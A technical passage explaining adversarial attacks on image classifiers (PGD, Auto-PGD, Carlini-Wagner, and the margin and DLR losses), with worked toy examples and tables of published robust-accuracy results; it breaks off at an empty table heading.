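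Iterative FGSM, an earlier version of PGD, starts at the original image and takes T steps of size ε/T. Its perturbation can never leave the box, as Tao, Long and colleagues (2025) point out in *Optimizing the Adversarial Perturbation with a Momentum-based Adaptive Matrix*. But a pixel value reaches the edge only if its gradient keeps the same sign at every step. PGD allows longer steps, so it needs the projection. It normally starts from a random point in the box.

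Mądry and colleagues trained their CIFAR-10 networks on PGD examples made with seven steps of 2/255 at ε = 8/255. Seven such steps cover 14/255, slightly less than the box's full width of 16/255. Their strongest test on CIFAR-10 used 20 steps, enough to cross the box two and a half times.

### Why a new gradient helps

Suppose an attacker splits FGSM's step into K equal parts, so that α = ε/K. By the bound for FGSM, the tangent plane at the start of each part can be wrong by at most βα²d/2, where β limits how fast the gradient changes and d is the number of pixel values. Over K steps, the errors add up to at most

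K × β(ε/K)²d/2 = βε²d/(2K).

Seven steps therefore cut the largest possible error to a seventh of FGSM's. This is the error in the gain predicted from the gradients along the path, so a small error does not guarantee that the path ends near the maximum. If we ignore projection, however, a step raises the loss whenever α is less than 2‖g_t‖₁/(βd).

The toy loss from the FGSM discussion, L(a, b) = 2 + a + b − 3ab, shows how PGD differs from FGSM. Its gradient is (1 − 3b, 1 − 3a), and at ε = 1 FGSM ended at a loss of 1 instead of the maximum of 5. The table traces PGD from (0.2, −0.1) with a step size of 0.25.

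| Step | a | b | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.20 | −0.10 | 2.16 |
| 1 | 0.45 | 0.15 | 2.40 |
| 2 | 0.70 | −0.10 | 2.81 |
| 3 | 0.95 | −0.35 | 3.60 |
| 4 | 1.00 | −0.60 | 4.20 |
| 5 | 1.00 | −0.85 | 4.70 |
| 6 | 1.00 | −1.00 | 5.00 |

The first step raises both inputs, as FGSM would. This moves a above 1/3, where the slope in b is negative, so PGD lowers b from the second step on. The projection stops a at 1 on the fourth step and b at −1 on the sixth. Every further step would push both inputs outwards, so PGD stays at the maximum.

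PGD succeeds because it corrects the direction of b. The random start alone would not have been enough, since a single step of size 1 from (0.2, −0.1), clipped to the box, ends at (1, 0.9) with a loss of 1.20.

Gradients also turn quickly on some real networks. In *Geometry Is Not Robustness*, Durgule (2026) attacked small networks trained on Fashion-MNIST, a set of greyscale clothing images, using 20 steps of 0.025 at ε = 0.1, and measured the cosine between successive gradients. At the first step, the cosine averaged 0.76 on a network trained with PGD at ε = 0.1, but only 0.20 on a network trained at ε = 0.2. On the second network, moving a quarter of the budget turned the gradient most of the way to a right angle.

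Mądry and colleagues found adversarial perturbations that have a negative inner product with the gradient at the original image. FGSM can't produce these, because it follows the signs of that gradient. They also plotted the loss along straight lines from five CIFAR-10 images to their FGSM and PGD examples. FGSM sometimes raised the loss faster close to the image, where its direction is steepest, but PGD always reached a higher loss towards the edge of the box.

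### When PGD goes in circles

PGD can also fail on the toy loss. From the origin with a step of 0.25, it moves to (0.25, 0.25), where the loss is 2.31. The next step takes it to (0.5, 0.5), where the loss is 2.25. Both slopes are negative there, so PGD returns to (0.25, 0.25) and alternates between the two points forever. If the attacker keeps only the last point, the result depends on whether the number of steps is odd or even.

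The bound on the step size explains the cycle. For this loss, β is 3 and d is 2, so a step is sure to raise the loss only if it is smaller than ‖g‖₁/3. At the origin, ‖g‖₁ is 2, so the limit is 0.67, well above the step size of 0.25. At (0.25, 0.25), ‖g‖₁ has fallen to 0.5 and the limit to 0.17, but the step size is still 0.25. The sign operation discards the size of the gradient, so PGD keeps taking steps of the same size as it approaches a point where the loss is flat.

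A shorter step gains very little here. With a step of 0.1, PGD cycles between losses of 2.33 and 2.32. The starting point is a bigger problem than the step size. When a equals b, the two slopes are also equal, so PGD moves both inputs together and never leaves the diagonal. The highest-loss point on the diagonal, (1/3, 1/3), is a saddle point, where the loss falls in both directions along the diagonal but rises on either side of it.

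Most random starts avoid this. PGD heads for one of the two maxima as soon as a and b are on opposite sides of 1/3. Until then it changes both by the same amount, and it cycles only if both cross 1/3 on the same step. With a step of 0.25, about 12% of starting points in the box lead to cycling, and halving the step roughly halves that share. Two independent random starts would both cycle only about 1.4% of the time.

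### Restarting 100,000 times

Mądry and colleagues used restarts to study whether PGD was finding good maxima in real networks, which was an open question in 2017. The loss of a deep network can have many local maxima, and a method that follows gradients may stop at any of them.

They first ran PGD 20 times on each of several images, from a different random point each time. The loss rose in much the same way in every run and levelled off after a few steps. They then took a few images from CIFAR-10 and from MNIST, the standard set of handwritten digits, and ran PGD on each from 100,000 random starting points. The final losses for a given image were tightly clustered, with no outliers, on both ordinary and adversarially trained networks.

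The runs found different maxima, about as far apart as random points in the box, and the angles between the perturbations were close to 90 degrees. Along the line between two maxima, the loss dipped in the middle but stayed considerably higher than at a random point. The box therefore seems to contain many separate maxima with nearly equal loss, in which case it hardly matters which one PGD reaches.

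Mądry and colleagues also conjectured that no attack based only on gradients of the loss would find much better maxima than PGD, though they acknowledged that isolated, much higher maxima might exist. The number of restarts roughly indicates how isolated these would have to be. If one starting point in 10,000 led to a much higher loss, 100,000 runs would almost certainly have found one. If only one in a million did, the chance would have been about 10%.

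The final losses could also cluster because every run used the same method, and a flaw in that method held them all back by a similar amount. For example, if a fixed step size stops each run slightly below its local maximum, the final losses will still be close together.

Mądry and colleagues also compared attacks by accuracy. The figures below are for a large CIFAR-10 network at ε = 8/255, trained in three ways.

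| Attack | Standard training | FGSM training | PGD training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.2% | 90.3% | 87.3% |
| FGSM | 32.7% | 95.1% | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 4.1% | 0.0% | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 3.5% | 0.0% | 45.8% |

On the PGD-trained network, replacing FGSM with seven-step PGD lowers accuracy by 6.1 points, and increasing the steps to 20 lowers it by another 4.2. Seven steps, the number used in training, were clearly too few for testing. The gap between FGSM and PGD is far larger on the other two networks, and PGD reduces the FGSM-trained network's accuracy to zero.

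Restarts lowered accuracy on MNIST despite the clustered losses. A single run of 40 steps left a PGD-trained network with 93.2% accuracy, and 20 runs of 40 steps lowered this to 90.4%. Lengthening the single run to 100 steps lowered accuracy only to 91.8%. These results are compatible with the clustering, because a tiny increase in loss near the decision boundary can change the network's prediction, and only one of the 20 runs has to succeed.

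### Fixed steps, plateaus and cycles

Methods that use only the sign of the gradient generally have the convergence problem seen on the toy loss. For example, sign descent on x², started at α/2 with a fixed step α, alternates between α/2 and −α/2 forever. *On Faster Convergence of Scaled Sign Gradient Descent* (2021) gives counterexamples showing that sign descent generally fails to converge even on smooth, strongly convex functions, where ordinary gradient descent with a small enough step does converge.

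*Error Feedback Fixes SignSGD and other Gradient Compression Schemes* (2019), which studies training neural networks with signed gradients, gives an example that closely parallels the toy loss's diagonal. It constructs a convex function of two variables whose gradient always has the sign pattern (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Signed steps therefore never change the sum of the variables, so a run that starts at (1, 1) cannot reach the minimum at the origin.

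Tao and colleagues show that PGD is ordinary projected gradient ascent, except that it divides each pixel's step by the size of that pixel's current gradient. A pixel with a tiny gradient therefore moves as far as one with a large gradient. If the attacker instead divides by the root mean square of all the gradients so far, and shrinks the overall step over time, the result is AdaGrad, an optimisation method that does converge on convex problems.

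In image classifiers, cycles tend to form on the surface of the box. *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025) found none in the interior. The paper suggests that cycles form when PGD moves toward a maximum outside the box. Some pixel values then stay at their limits, while others step back and forth across their best value. Most of the cycles it describes contain two points, though cycles of four or more were fairly common on the small CIFAR images.

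In one CIFAR-10 run, the cosine between successive signed gradients settled at about 0.7 once PGD was alternating between two points. No gradient entries were zero, so about 85% of the signs must have matched from one step to the next. A pixel value whose gradient sign stays the same keeps moving in one direction until it reaches its limit. About 85% of the pixel values were therefore stuck at their limits, and the other 15% were moving back and forth.

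In *WITCHcraft*, Chiang, Geiping and colleagues (2019) tried to break up cycles by drawing a separate random step size, between zero and twice the usual size, for every pixel value at every step. On the toy loss, this would free PGD from the diagonal because a and b would move by different amounts. They tested the method on the PGD-trained networks released by Mądry and colleagues.

| Network | Steps | Accuracy under PGD | Accuracy with random step sizes |
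|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 47.04% | 45.92% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 45.29% | 45.20% |
| MNIST | 100 | 92.52% | 91.68% |
| MNIST | 500 | 91.91% | 91.00% |

On CIFAR-10, random step sizes lowered accuracy by about a point more than a fixed step size at 20 steps, but made almost no difference at 100. On MNIST, the gap was as large at 500 steps as at 100, so extra steps did not make up for the fixed step size there.

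The best fixed step size also varies between networks. Croce and Hein ran PGD with three step sizes on dozens of published defences, using 100 steps and five restarts. The last column shows their attack, Auto-PGD, with the same budget. All the attacks maximised cross-entropy, and the figures are robust accuracies.

| Defended network | Step ε/10 | Step ε/4 | Step 2ε | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
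| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 44.93% | 44.83% | 46.46% | 44.56% |
| Mądry and colleagues, MNIST | 90.75% | 90.88% | 91.97% | 89.40% |
| Carmon and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 62.01% | 61.86% | 63.15% | 61.47% |
| Mustafa and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 17.04% | 13.79% | 4.39% | 4.48% |
| Zhang and Wang, CIFAR-10 | 67.38% | 66.79% | 57.31% | 62.03% |

A step of 2ε is the worst choice on the first three networks, as one might expect since it can cross the whole box, but it is the best by a wide margin on the last two. Croce and Hein think that defences like these last two make the loss surface unsuitable for following gradients, and that PGD with such long steps works as a partly informed random search. Using only a step of ε/4 would have overestimated the robustness of Zhang and Wang's network by more than nine points.

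### Auto-PGD

Croce and Hein designed Auto-PGD to adjust the step size automatically. They criticised standard PGD for using a fixed step, ignoring how many iterations remain, and not adapting when progress stops. The attacker sets only the number of iterations, N.

The step size η starts at 2ε. Each iteration first makes an ordinary PGD step to a trial point z:

z = project(x_k + η · sign(g_k)).

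It then moves three quarters of the way towards z and adds a quarter of the previous move:

x_{k+1} = project(x_k + 0.75(z − x_k) + 0.25(x_k − x_{k−1})).

The last term is momentum, which damps back-and-forth movement by carrying some of the previous direction into the new step. This damping matters most while the steps are large. The algorithm also records the point with the highest loss so far.

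At certain checkpoints it decides whether to halve η. It does so if either of these conditions holds:

- Fewer than 75% of the steps since the last checkpoint raised the loss.
- The step size was not halved at the last checkpoint, and the highest loss has not improved since then.

After halving η, it continues from the best point found so far. The first condition detects a two-point cycle, in which at most half of the steps raise the loss. A four-point cycle with three small rises and one large fall would not trigger the first condition, but it would trigger the second.

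The first checkpoint comes after 22% of the iterations, and the intervals between checkpoints then shrink to 6%. With N = 100, the checkpoints fall at iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If the algorithm halves η at every checkpoint, the step size falls from 2ε to ε/64 for the last few iterations. The large early steps explore the whole box, and the small later steps increase the loss within the best region found. A larger N lengthens both stages, so the first 25 iterations of a 1,000-iteration run differ from a complete 25-iteration run.

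Croce and Hein compared the losses reached by PGD and Auto-PGD on four adversarially trained networks, two for MNIST and two for CIFAR-10. They gave PGD 1,000 iterations and the same momentum as Auto-PGD, and tried seven fixed step sizes from ε/100 to 2ε. They ran Auto-PGD with budgets of 25, 50, 100, 200, 400 and 1,000 iterations. Auto-PGD reached a higher average cross-entropy than every version of PGD at every budget. PGD's loss levelled off at every step size, while Auto-PGD's loss rose more slowly with a larger budget but ended higher.

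This is evidence that the plateaus in PGD's loss curves are not always true maxima. It also qualifies the conjecture by Mądry and colleagues, since Auto-PGD, like PGD, uses only gradients. But the effect on accuracy was usually small. Compared with the best plain PGD in the table above, Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy by 0.27 points on their CIFAR-10 network and 1.35 points on their MNIST network.

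When all attacks maximised cross-entropy, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy than the best of six PGD versions on 32 of 43 defended networks. Its average robust accuracy was 54.00%, against 54.84% for the best single PGD setting, which used momentum and a step of ε/4. On most of the other 11 networks, the extreme step of 2ε worked best.

Auto-PGD's result still depends on where it starts. When it starts at the origin of the toy loss, its rules update a and b identically, so it can never leave the diagonal or exceed a loss of 2.33.

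In AttackBench, an independent comparison, Cinà and colleagues searched for the smallest budget at which each attack succeeds and scored the attack by how close it came to the best result from any attack in the benchmark. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97.5%, the basic iterative method (PGD without a random start) 94.6% and FGSM 62.9%. No attack that ranked first in a category used a fixed step size. On ImageNet, though, the basic iterative method scored 98% and the better of two Auto-PGD implementations scored 97%.

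### Detecting cycles

Doldo and colleagues use PGD's cycles to save time. With a fixed step and no momentum, each PGD step depends only on the current point, so if PGD returns to a perturbation it has already visited, it repeats the same sequence of points forever. None of those points caused a misclassification the first time, so repeating them won't either, and the attacker can stop.

Storing every perturbation would take a lot of memory, so the method stores a hash of each one (a short code computed from all its values) and checks whether that hash has appeared before. The attack ends when the network misclassifies the image, a hash repeats or the iterations run out.

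They tested 12 defended networks, allowing up to 1,000 steps of size ε/4 per image. Robust accuracy was the same with and without cycle detection in every case, as the argument implies. The amount of computation saved varied widely.

| Network | Robust accuracy, both methods | Total steps, plain PGD | Total steps, cycle detection | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-L | 58.15% | 29.1 million | 2.7 million | 90.8% |
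| ImageNet, ViT-B-ConvStem | 55.03% | 27.6 million | 16.1 million | 41.7% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.19% | 4.8 million | 0.2 million | 96.2% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (EDM) | 44.93% | 4.5 million | 4.4 million | 1.7% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 62.01% | 6.2 million | 3.4 million | 45.8% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 59.05% | 5.9 million | 0.3 million | 95.4% |

Successful PGD attacks took a median of two or three steps on every network. Nearly all the computation went into images on which PGD never succeeded. On the XCiT-L12 network for CIFAR-10, PGD was typically in a cycle after 40 steps on these images, so the other 960 steps were wasted. On the adaptive smoothing network, more than half of such images showed no cycle within 1,000 steps.

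Stopping at a repeated point does not reduce the highest loss found, because the attack has already visited every point it would reach. The attacker does need to keep the point with the highest loss instead of the last one. Stopping at the first misclassification, however, can lower the final loss a great deal.

### Does Auto-PGD really beat fixed steps?

Doldo and colleagues also report that PGD with a fixed step often matches or beats Auto-PGD. They compared the two on seven CIFAR networks at ε = 8/255, using cross-entropy loss and 500 iterations per image, which they split over five random starts for Auto-PGD. They also tested PGD with jumps, which moves to a new random point whenever it detects a cycle. The figures are robust accuracies.

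| Network | Auto-PGD | PGD, fixed step | PGD with jumps |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (EDM) | 56.48% | 45.02% | 45.03% |
| CIFAR-100, XCiT-L12 | 38.46% | 38.93% | 38.68% |
| CIFAR-100, WRN-70-16 | 48.41% | 48.19% | 47.85% |
| CIFAR-100, adaptive smoothing (TRADES) | 51.01% | 40.30% | 40.33% |
| CIFAR-10, Carmon and colleagues | 69.35% | 62.02% | 61.92% |
| CIFAR-10, XCiT-L12 | 70.09% | 59.05% | 58.78% |
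| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 58.38% | 59.61% | 59.34% |

Auto-PGD and fixed-step PGD are within 1.3 points of each other on three of the networks, and Auto-PGD is ahead on two of those three. On the other four networks, fixed-step PGD is ahead by 7 to 11 points.

Doldo and colleagues argue that Croce and Hein compared Auto-PGD with a weak baseline. Croce and Hein split PGD's 500 steps into five runs of 100, so any run that entered a cycle wasted its remaining steps. Jumping to a new point would have used those steps better. But in Doldo and colleagues' results, jumping never lowered robust accuracy by more than 0.34 points, so the wasted steps cannot explain gaps of 7 to 11 points.

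The network by Carmon and colleagues is more informative because both groups tested it with the same ε and the same loss. Their figures for fixed-step PGD are close, at 61.86% and 62.02%, but their figures for Auto-PGD differ widely. Croce and Hein report 61.47%, and 61.74% for 100 iterations without restarts, whereas Doldo and colleagues report 69.35% with five times as many iterations. The groups therefore disagree on this network almost entirely about how well Auto-PGD performed, and more iterations should not have made it so much worse.

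The most likely cause is a difference in software or settings. In *Evaluating the Evaluators*, Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025) warn that the same attack can give very different results in different libraries. On CIFAR-10 under the ℓ∞ norm, Auto-PGD scored 97.5% in AttackBench with its original code but 77.5% with the ART library. On ImageNet, the original code scored only 39.1%, while another implementation with a different default loss scored 97%. However, Doldo and colleagues used Croce and Hein's own Auto-PGD code, from AutoAttack, and found that changing the loss made little difference. Their results do not show which setting, if any, was responsible.

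Croce and Hein compared both cross-entropy and robust accuracy, while Doldo and colleagues compared only robust accuracy and stopped PGD at the first misclassification. Doldo and colleagues' results support using fixed-step PGD as a first test that takes little compute, but they do not contradict the finding that Auto-PGD reaches a higher loss.

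## The Carlini-Wagner attack and the choice of loss

Researchers use the name "Carlini-Wagner" for two different attacks. The original looks for the smallest change that causes a misclassification, with no perturbation budget. The other is a form of PGD that keeps the budget, steps and projection but maximizes a difference between logits instead of cross-entropy. The original normally ends at a low loss by design, while the PGD version increases its objective as far as the budget allows.

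### The original attack

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, wanted the smallest δ that makes a model choose a particular wrong class t, the target. Because the model's choice changes abruptly, they replaced this condition with a penalty f that is zero or less exactly when the model chooses t. In the ℓ2 version of the attack, they minimised

‖δ‖² + c · f(x + δ),

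where the constant c sets the weight of the penalty relative to the distance. They tried seven penalties and built the attack on a difference between logits:

f(x + δ) = max(max zᵢ − z_t, −κ), with the inner maximum over every class i except t.

The inner difference is the strongest other class's lead over the target. It is positive at the start, zero at the decision boundary and negative once the target is ahead. The outer maximum, called a hinge, keeps f from falling below −κ, so f stops decreasing once the target's lead reaches the confidence parameter κ. Carlini and Wagner used κ = 0 in their main experiments.

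The attack must also keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Clipping after each step disturbs optimisers that carry momentum from one step to the next. Clipping inside the objective can trap a pixel value that has left the valid range, because the gradient there is zero. Carlini and Wagner instead wrote each pixel value as ½(tanh(w) + 1) and searched over w, which can be any number. Since tanh lies between −1 and 1, the pixel value always lies between 0 and 1. This does not limit the size of the change to the image.

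Carlini and Wagner minimised the objective with Adam, an optimiser that adapts the step size for each variable. Gradient descent, with or without momentum, found equally good solutions but took longer.

The choice of c matters more. If c is too small, the distance term dominates and the attack stays close to the original image without changing the label. If c is too large, the first steps go wherever f falls fastest, regardless of distance, and the attack ends further from the original than necessary. On MNIST, the attack rarely worked with c below 0.1. With c above 1 it always worked, but it changed the images more than it needed to. The attack therefore uses a binary search for the smallest c that succeeds. In their comparison of penalties, Carlini and Wagner tried 20 values of c for each image, with 10,000 Adam steps for each value, which adds up to 200,000 gradient computations per image.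 A fairly long PGD run takes 100.

In that comparison, the logit difference succeeded for every randomly chosen target, at an average ℓ2 distance of 3.47. Cross-entropy also always succeeded but needed an average distance of 4.35. Three penalties based on probabilities failed about half the time. Carlini and Wagner attribute this to the constant c, because no single value works for a penalty based on probabilities. Near the original image, the target's probability barely responds to small changes, so c has to be huge for the attack to make progress (about a million, on average, for one of these penalties). Closer to the boundary, the probability responds strongly, and the same c makes the distance term negligible. Logits change almost linearly between the original image and the boundary, so one value of c works throughout.

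The finished attack found much smaller changes than earlier attacks did. On CIFAR-10, its average distance for the easiest target was 0.17, compared with 0.85 for DeepFool, another minimum-norm attack.

### Why the original stops at the boundary

With κ = 0, the penalty is constant once the model classifies the image as the target class. From then on, as *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) points out, the algorithm only minimises the distance to the original image. This pulls the perturbed image back to the decision boundary.

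A made-up two-class model makes this concrete. Suppose the margin rises steadily with the distance r from the original image, so that m = 2r − 3. The model is correct at the start and reaches its boundary at r = 1.5. The attack minimises

r² + c · max(3 − 2r, −κ).

While m is below κ, the slope of this objective is 2r − 2c, so the attack moves outwards until r = c. Once m exceeds κ, the slope is 2r, and moving further outwards increases the objective. With κ = 0, the attack stops at r = 1 and fails if c = 1, but stops exactly on the boundary, at r = 1.5, for any c of 1.5 or more, even 1,000. A larger κ would push it past the boundary. The table uses the two-class formula for cross-entropy, ln(1 + e^m).

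| κ | Smallest c that reaches margin κ | Distance r | Final margin | Cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5.01 |
| 50 | 26.5 | 26.5 | 50 | 50.00 |

If the attack reaches its target lead κ, its final loss is at least ln(1 + e^κ) on a model with more than two classes. The final loss therefore depends mostly on κ, not on how well the attack searches. For example, a perfect search with κ = 0 on a two-class model still ends at a loss of 0.69.

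A higher κ also requires a larger change to the image, as the distances in the table show. *Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last Hidden Layer Activations for Adversarial Robustness* (2022) describes the same pattern on normally trained networks, where the default setting gives examples close to the boundary and high-confidence examples lie further away. On a real image, a lead of 50 may require a change far larger than the usual budgets allow, or may be impossible.

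### PGD on the logit difference

The PGD version replaces cross-entropy with the margin m and leaves the rest of PGD unchanged. It has no distance term, and attackers usually omit the hinge or set κ so high that the hinge has no effect. In the two-class example with a budget of 4, this attack moves to r = 4 and reaches a loss of 5.01, while the original attack with κ = 0 stops at a loss of 0.69 whatever the budget.

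The Carlini-Wagner attack ranks alongside PGD for the loss it reaches only in the version that runs PGD on the Carlini-Wagner loss. With its default setting, the original attack belongs with those that finish at the decision boundary. Mądry and colleagues tested the PGD version, and *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing* (Gowal, Uesato and colleagues, 2019) found that it performed about as well as PGD on cross-entropy for most models and slightly better for some.

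The bounds that link cross-entropy to the margin explain why the results are usually close. Let m* be the largest margin within the budget. A perturbation that reaches m* has a cross-entropy of at least ln(1 + e^m*). No allowed perturbation has a larger margin, so none has a cross-entropy above ln(1 + (K − 1)e^m*). Maximising the margin therefore gives a cross-entropy within ln(K − 1) of the maximum, or about 2.2 for ten classes.

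By the same argument, a perfect search on cross-entropy reaches a margin of at least m* − ln(K − 1), so it can miss an existing adversarial example only if m* is no more than about 2.2 for ten classes, or 6.9 for 1,000 classes. These limits assume perfect searches, and real searches on cross-entropy sometimes fall short of m* by much more.

### When the cross-entropy gradient vanishes

The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to the image is

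∇CE = Σ pᵢ ∇(zᵢ − z_y), where the sum runs over every wrong class i.

The gradient of the margin is ∇(z_j − z_y), where j is the wrong class with the largest logit. If a model is very confident in the right answer, pᵢ is close to zero for every wrong class i, and so is the gradient of cross-entropy. The gradient of the margin contains no probabilities, so it does not shrink in this way.

In exact arithmetic, a tiny gradient would not hinder PGD under an ℓ∞ budget, because PGD uses only the gradient's signs. With two classes, the two gradients always have the same signs, so both versions of PGD would take identical steps. But a computer rounds a small enough number to exactly zero, which has no sign, so PGD leaves that pixel unchanged.

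In *Efficient Loss Function by Minimizing the Detrimental Effect of Floating-point Errors*, Yu and Xu calculated that the gradient becomes zero once the true class leads the next class by about 16.64 in half precision (16-bit numbers), 103.28 in single precision or 744.44 in double precision. At these gaps, e^(−gap) reaches the smallest positive number each format can store.

Carlini and Wagner had found the problem in defensive distillation, a defence that reportedly cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%. The defender trains a network with its logits divided by a temperature T, then uses it without the division. Training compensates by making the logits about T times larger. With T = 100, the average sum of the logits' absolute values rose from 5.8 to 482, and most gradients of cross-entropy rounded to zero. Carlini and Wagner's own attack uses logits, and it succeeded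 on every image. Dividing the logits by T again made one older attack work. It did not help FGSM, and they could not explain why.

Croce and Hein tested the effect of scale by itself. Dividing all the logits by the same constant doesn't change a network's predictions, so its true robustness stays the same. They took a CIFAR-10 network by Atzmon and colleagues, divided its logits by 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, and ran 100 steps of PGD on cross-entropy each time. Without division, almost every entry of the gradient was zero and the attack achieved very little. Rescaling alone sharply lowered the measured robust accuracy. Yu and Xu found that the gaps between this network's two largest logits run into the thousands, far beyond the limit for single precision.

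Auto-PGD's adaptive steps do not solve the problem either. With cross-entropy loss, Auto-PGD lowered this network's accuracy only from 81.30% on clean inputs to 79.67%. With a loss based on logits, it lowered accuracy to 44.50%.

### Removing the scale: the DLR loss

The loss behind that last figure is Croce and Hein's difference of logits ratio (DLR). They pointed out that the margin also depends on the scale of the logits, so an extreme rescaling could in principle mask its gradient too. DLR divides the margin by another difference between logits:

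DLR = (max zᵢ − z_y) / (z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎),

where the maximum is over the wrong classes, and z₍₁₎ and z₍₃₎ are the largest and third-largest of all the logits. Multiplying every logit by the same positive number has no effect on the ratio. The table shows this for a three-class model that is correct, with the true class first.

| Logits | Total probability of wrong classes | Margin | DLR |
|---|---|---|---|
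| 5, 3, 1 | 0.13 | −2 | −0.5 |
| 50, 30, 10 | 2 × 10⁻⁹ | −20 | −0.5 |
| 500, 300, 100 | 1 × 10⁻⁸⁷ | −200 | −0.5 |

In single precision, the last probability is zero.

DLR does not depend on the scale of the logits, so a high DLR does not guarantee a high cross-entropy. If the highest-scoring wrong class has a logit of 0.1, the true class 0 and the third class −0.1, DLR is 0.5 and cross-entropy is 1.10. Multiplying all three logits by 100 leaves DLR at 0.5 but raises cross-entropy to 10.00.

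Croce and Hein compared the three losses on 43 defended networks. The table gives the average robust accuracy for each loss under its best single PGD setting.

| Loss | PGD | Auto-PGD |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 54.84% | 54.00% |
| Margin | 50.42% | 49.46% |
| DLR | 50.47% | 48.53% |

Replacing cross-entropy with either of the other losses lowers the average by 4.4 to 5.5 points. Replacing PGD with Auto-PGD lowers it by only 0.8 to 1.9 points, so the choice of loss mattered more here than the choice of step size.

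These averages include several defences on which cross-entropy fails badly. On individual networks, DLR was up to 21 points better than the margin and never more than 5 points worse, so its main advantage is that it avoids severe failures. *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* compared the losses on 25 networks from a public collection of robust models, using ordinary PGD. The margin gave a lower robust accuracy than DLR on all 25 networks. Compared with cross-entropy, it gave a lower robust accuracy on 22, a higher one on two and the same on one. Its average advantage over cross-entropy was about 1.5 points on CIFAR-10, 2.5 on CIFAR-100 (a similar dataset with 100 classes) and 0.8 on ImageNet.

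Cross-entropy did better than DLR on randomised defences, whose predictions can vary from one run to the next. On all nine that Croce and Hein tested, Auto-PGD gave a lower robust accuracy with cross-entropy. A narrowly misclassified input may be classified correctly on another run, and maximising cross-entropy keeps lowering the model's confidence in the true class even after misclassification.

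### Which wrong class to push towards

Rounding to zero explains the extreme failures but not the gaps of one or two points on ordinary networks. The direction of the gradient also matters. Cross-entropy raises all the wrong classes at once, in proportion to their probabilities, so part of each step goes to classes that will never overtake the true class. The margin loss raises only the current highest-scoring wrong class, which may be unable to overtake the true class within the perturbation budget.

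Gowal and colleagues give a one-dimensional example of the second problem. As the input increases, the score of one wrong class approaches that of the true class but never exceeds it. As the input decreases, the score of another wrong class does exceed it. PGD on the margin follows whichever wrong class has the higher score at its random starting point, so half of its runs increase the input and fail. With two runs, the attack succeeds 75% of the time.

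Their remedy, MultiTargeted, runs PGD once for each wrong class k, maximising z_k − z_y. They proved that this finds the best attack on any linear model if the set of allowed perturbations is convex. On random linear models with three classes, ordinary PGD with two starts found only 96.16% of the possible misclassifications. The guarantee does not extend to deep networks, but MultiTargeted lowered the accuracy of Mądry and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network to 44.03%.

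Croce and Hein made a targeted version of DLR for the same reason. On Zhang and Wang's network, a single run of Auto-PGD on cross-entropy reduced robust accuracy to 64.42%, ordinary DLR with five restarts reduced it to 48.96%, and targeted DLR, run against nine classes in turn, reduced it to 37.29%. The targeted version used more computation, so not all of the difference between the two DLR results comes from the loss.

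*Alternating Objectives* combined losses within a single run instead. PGD maximized cross-entropy for the first 50 steps and the margin loss for the last 50. On all 25 networks, this gave lower robust accuracy than 100 steps on either loss alone. Compared with the better single loss, alternating lowered robust accuracy by an average of 1.05 points on CIFAR-10 and 2.08 on ImageNet. Alternating between the margin loss and DLR changed almost nothing, probably because both compare the true class with the highest-scoring wrong class.

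In 2020, Sriramanan, Addepalli and colleagues, in *Guided Adversarial Attack for Evaluating and Enhancing Adversarial Defenses*, had also tried to improve the early steps. Their attack, GAMA, maximises the difference between the probabilities of the leading wrong class and the true class. It adds a term that rewards any movement of the probabilities away from their values on the clean image, and reduces that term to zero during the run. GAMA performs well on most networks, but the rounding problem returns because it uses probabilities. In Yu and Xu's tests, Atzmon and colleagues' network kept 79.69% robust accuracy under GAMA, against 40.07% under PGD on the margin.

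### More images fooled at a lower loss

An attack that maximises something other than cross-entropy can fool more images and yet reach a lower cross-entropy. *SDM* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a ten-class network at ε = 8/255. One perturbation lowered the probability of the true class to 30.25%, but the most likely wrong class had only 20.24%, so the network still classified the image correctly, with a cross-entropy of 1.196. Another perturbation of the same image left the true class at 34.74% but raised a wrong class to 57.45%, which fooled the network at a lower cross-entropy of 1.057.

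Liu and colleagues then counted such cases on adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks. On a ResNet-18, a Carlini-Wagner attack held within the budget fooled the network on 190 images where PGD failed, although PGD's cross-entropy on those images was on average 0.105 higher than the Carlini-Wagner attack's. Results were similar on two other networks, where the Carlini-Wagner attack succeeded and PGD failed on 192 and 202 images.

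However, the Carlini-Wagner attack did not fool more images overall. On a ResNet-34, it alone succeeded on 1.57% of the test images and PGD alone succeeded on 1.84%. Liu and colleagues describe their version as minimising the perturbation directly, so it may still contain the original distance term. That would fit their ℓ2 results on CIFAR-10, because an attack that minimises the perturbation would gain little from a larger budget. Raising the budget from 2.5 to 3.0 increased the Carlini-Wagner attack's success rate only from 94.73% to 94.74%, while PGD reached 99.99%.

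### Newer losses: MIFPE and SDM

MIFPE, a loss Yu and Xu published in 2023, keeps cross-entropy but rescales the logits at every step. It divides them by the current gap between the two largest, so the gap becomes about 1, and treats the divisor as a constant when computing the gradient. Yu and Xu compared it with the other losses using 100 PGD steps with momentum and a shrinking step size. The figures are robust accuracies on CIFAR-10, and the last column gives the best recorded result from much larger combinations of attacks.

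| Defence | Cross-entropy | Margin | DLR | MIFPE | Best known |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
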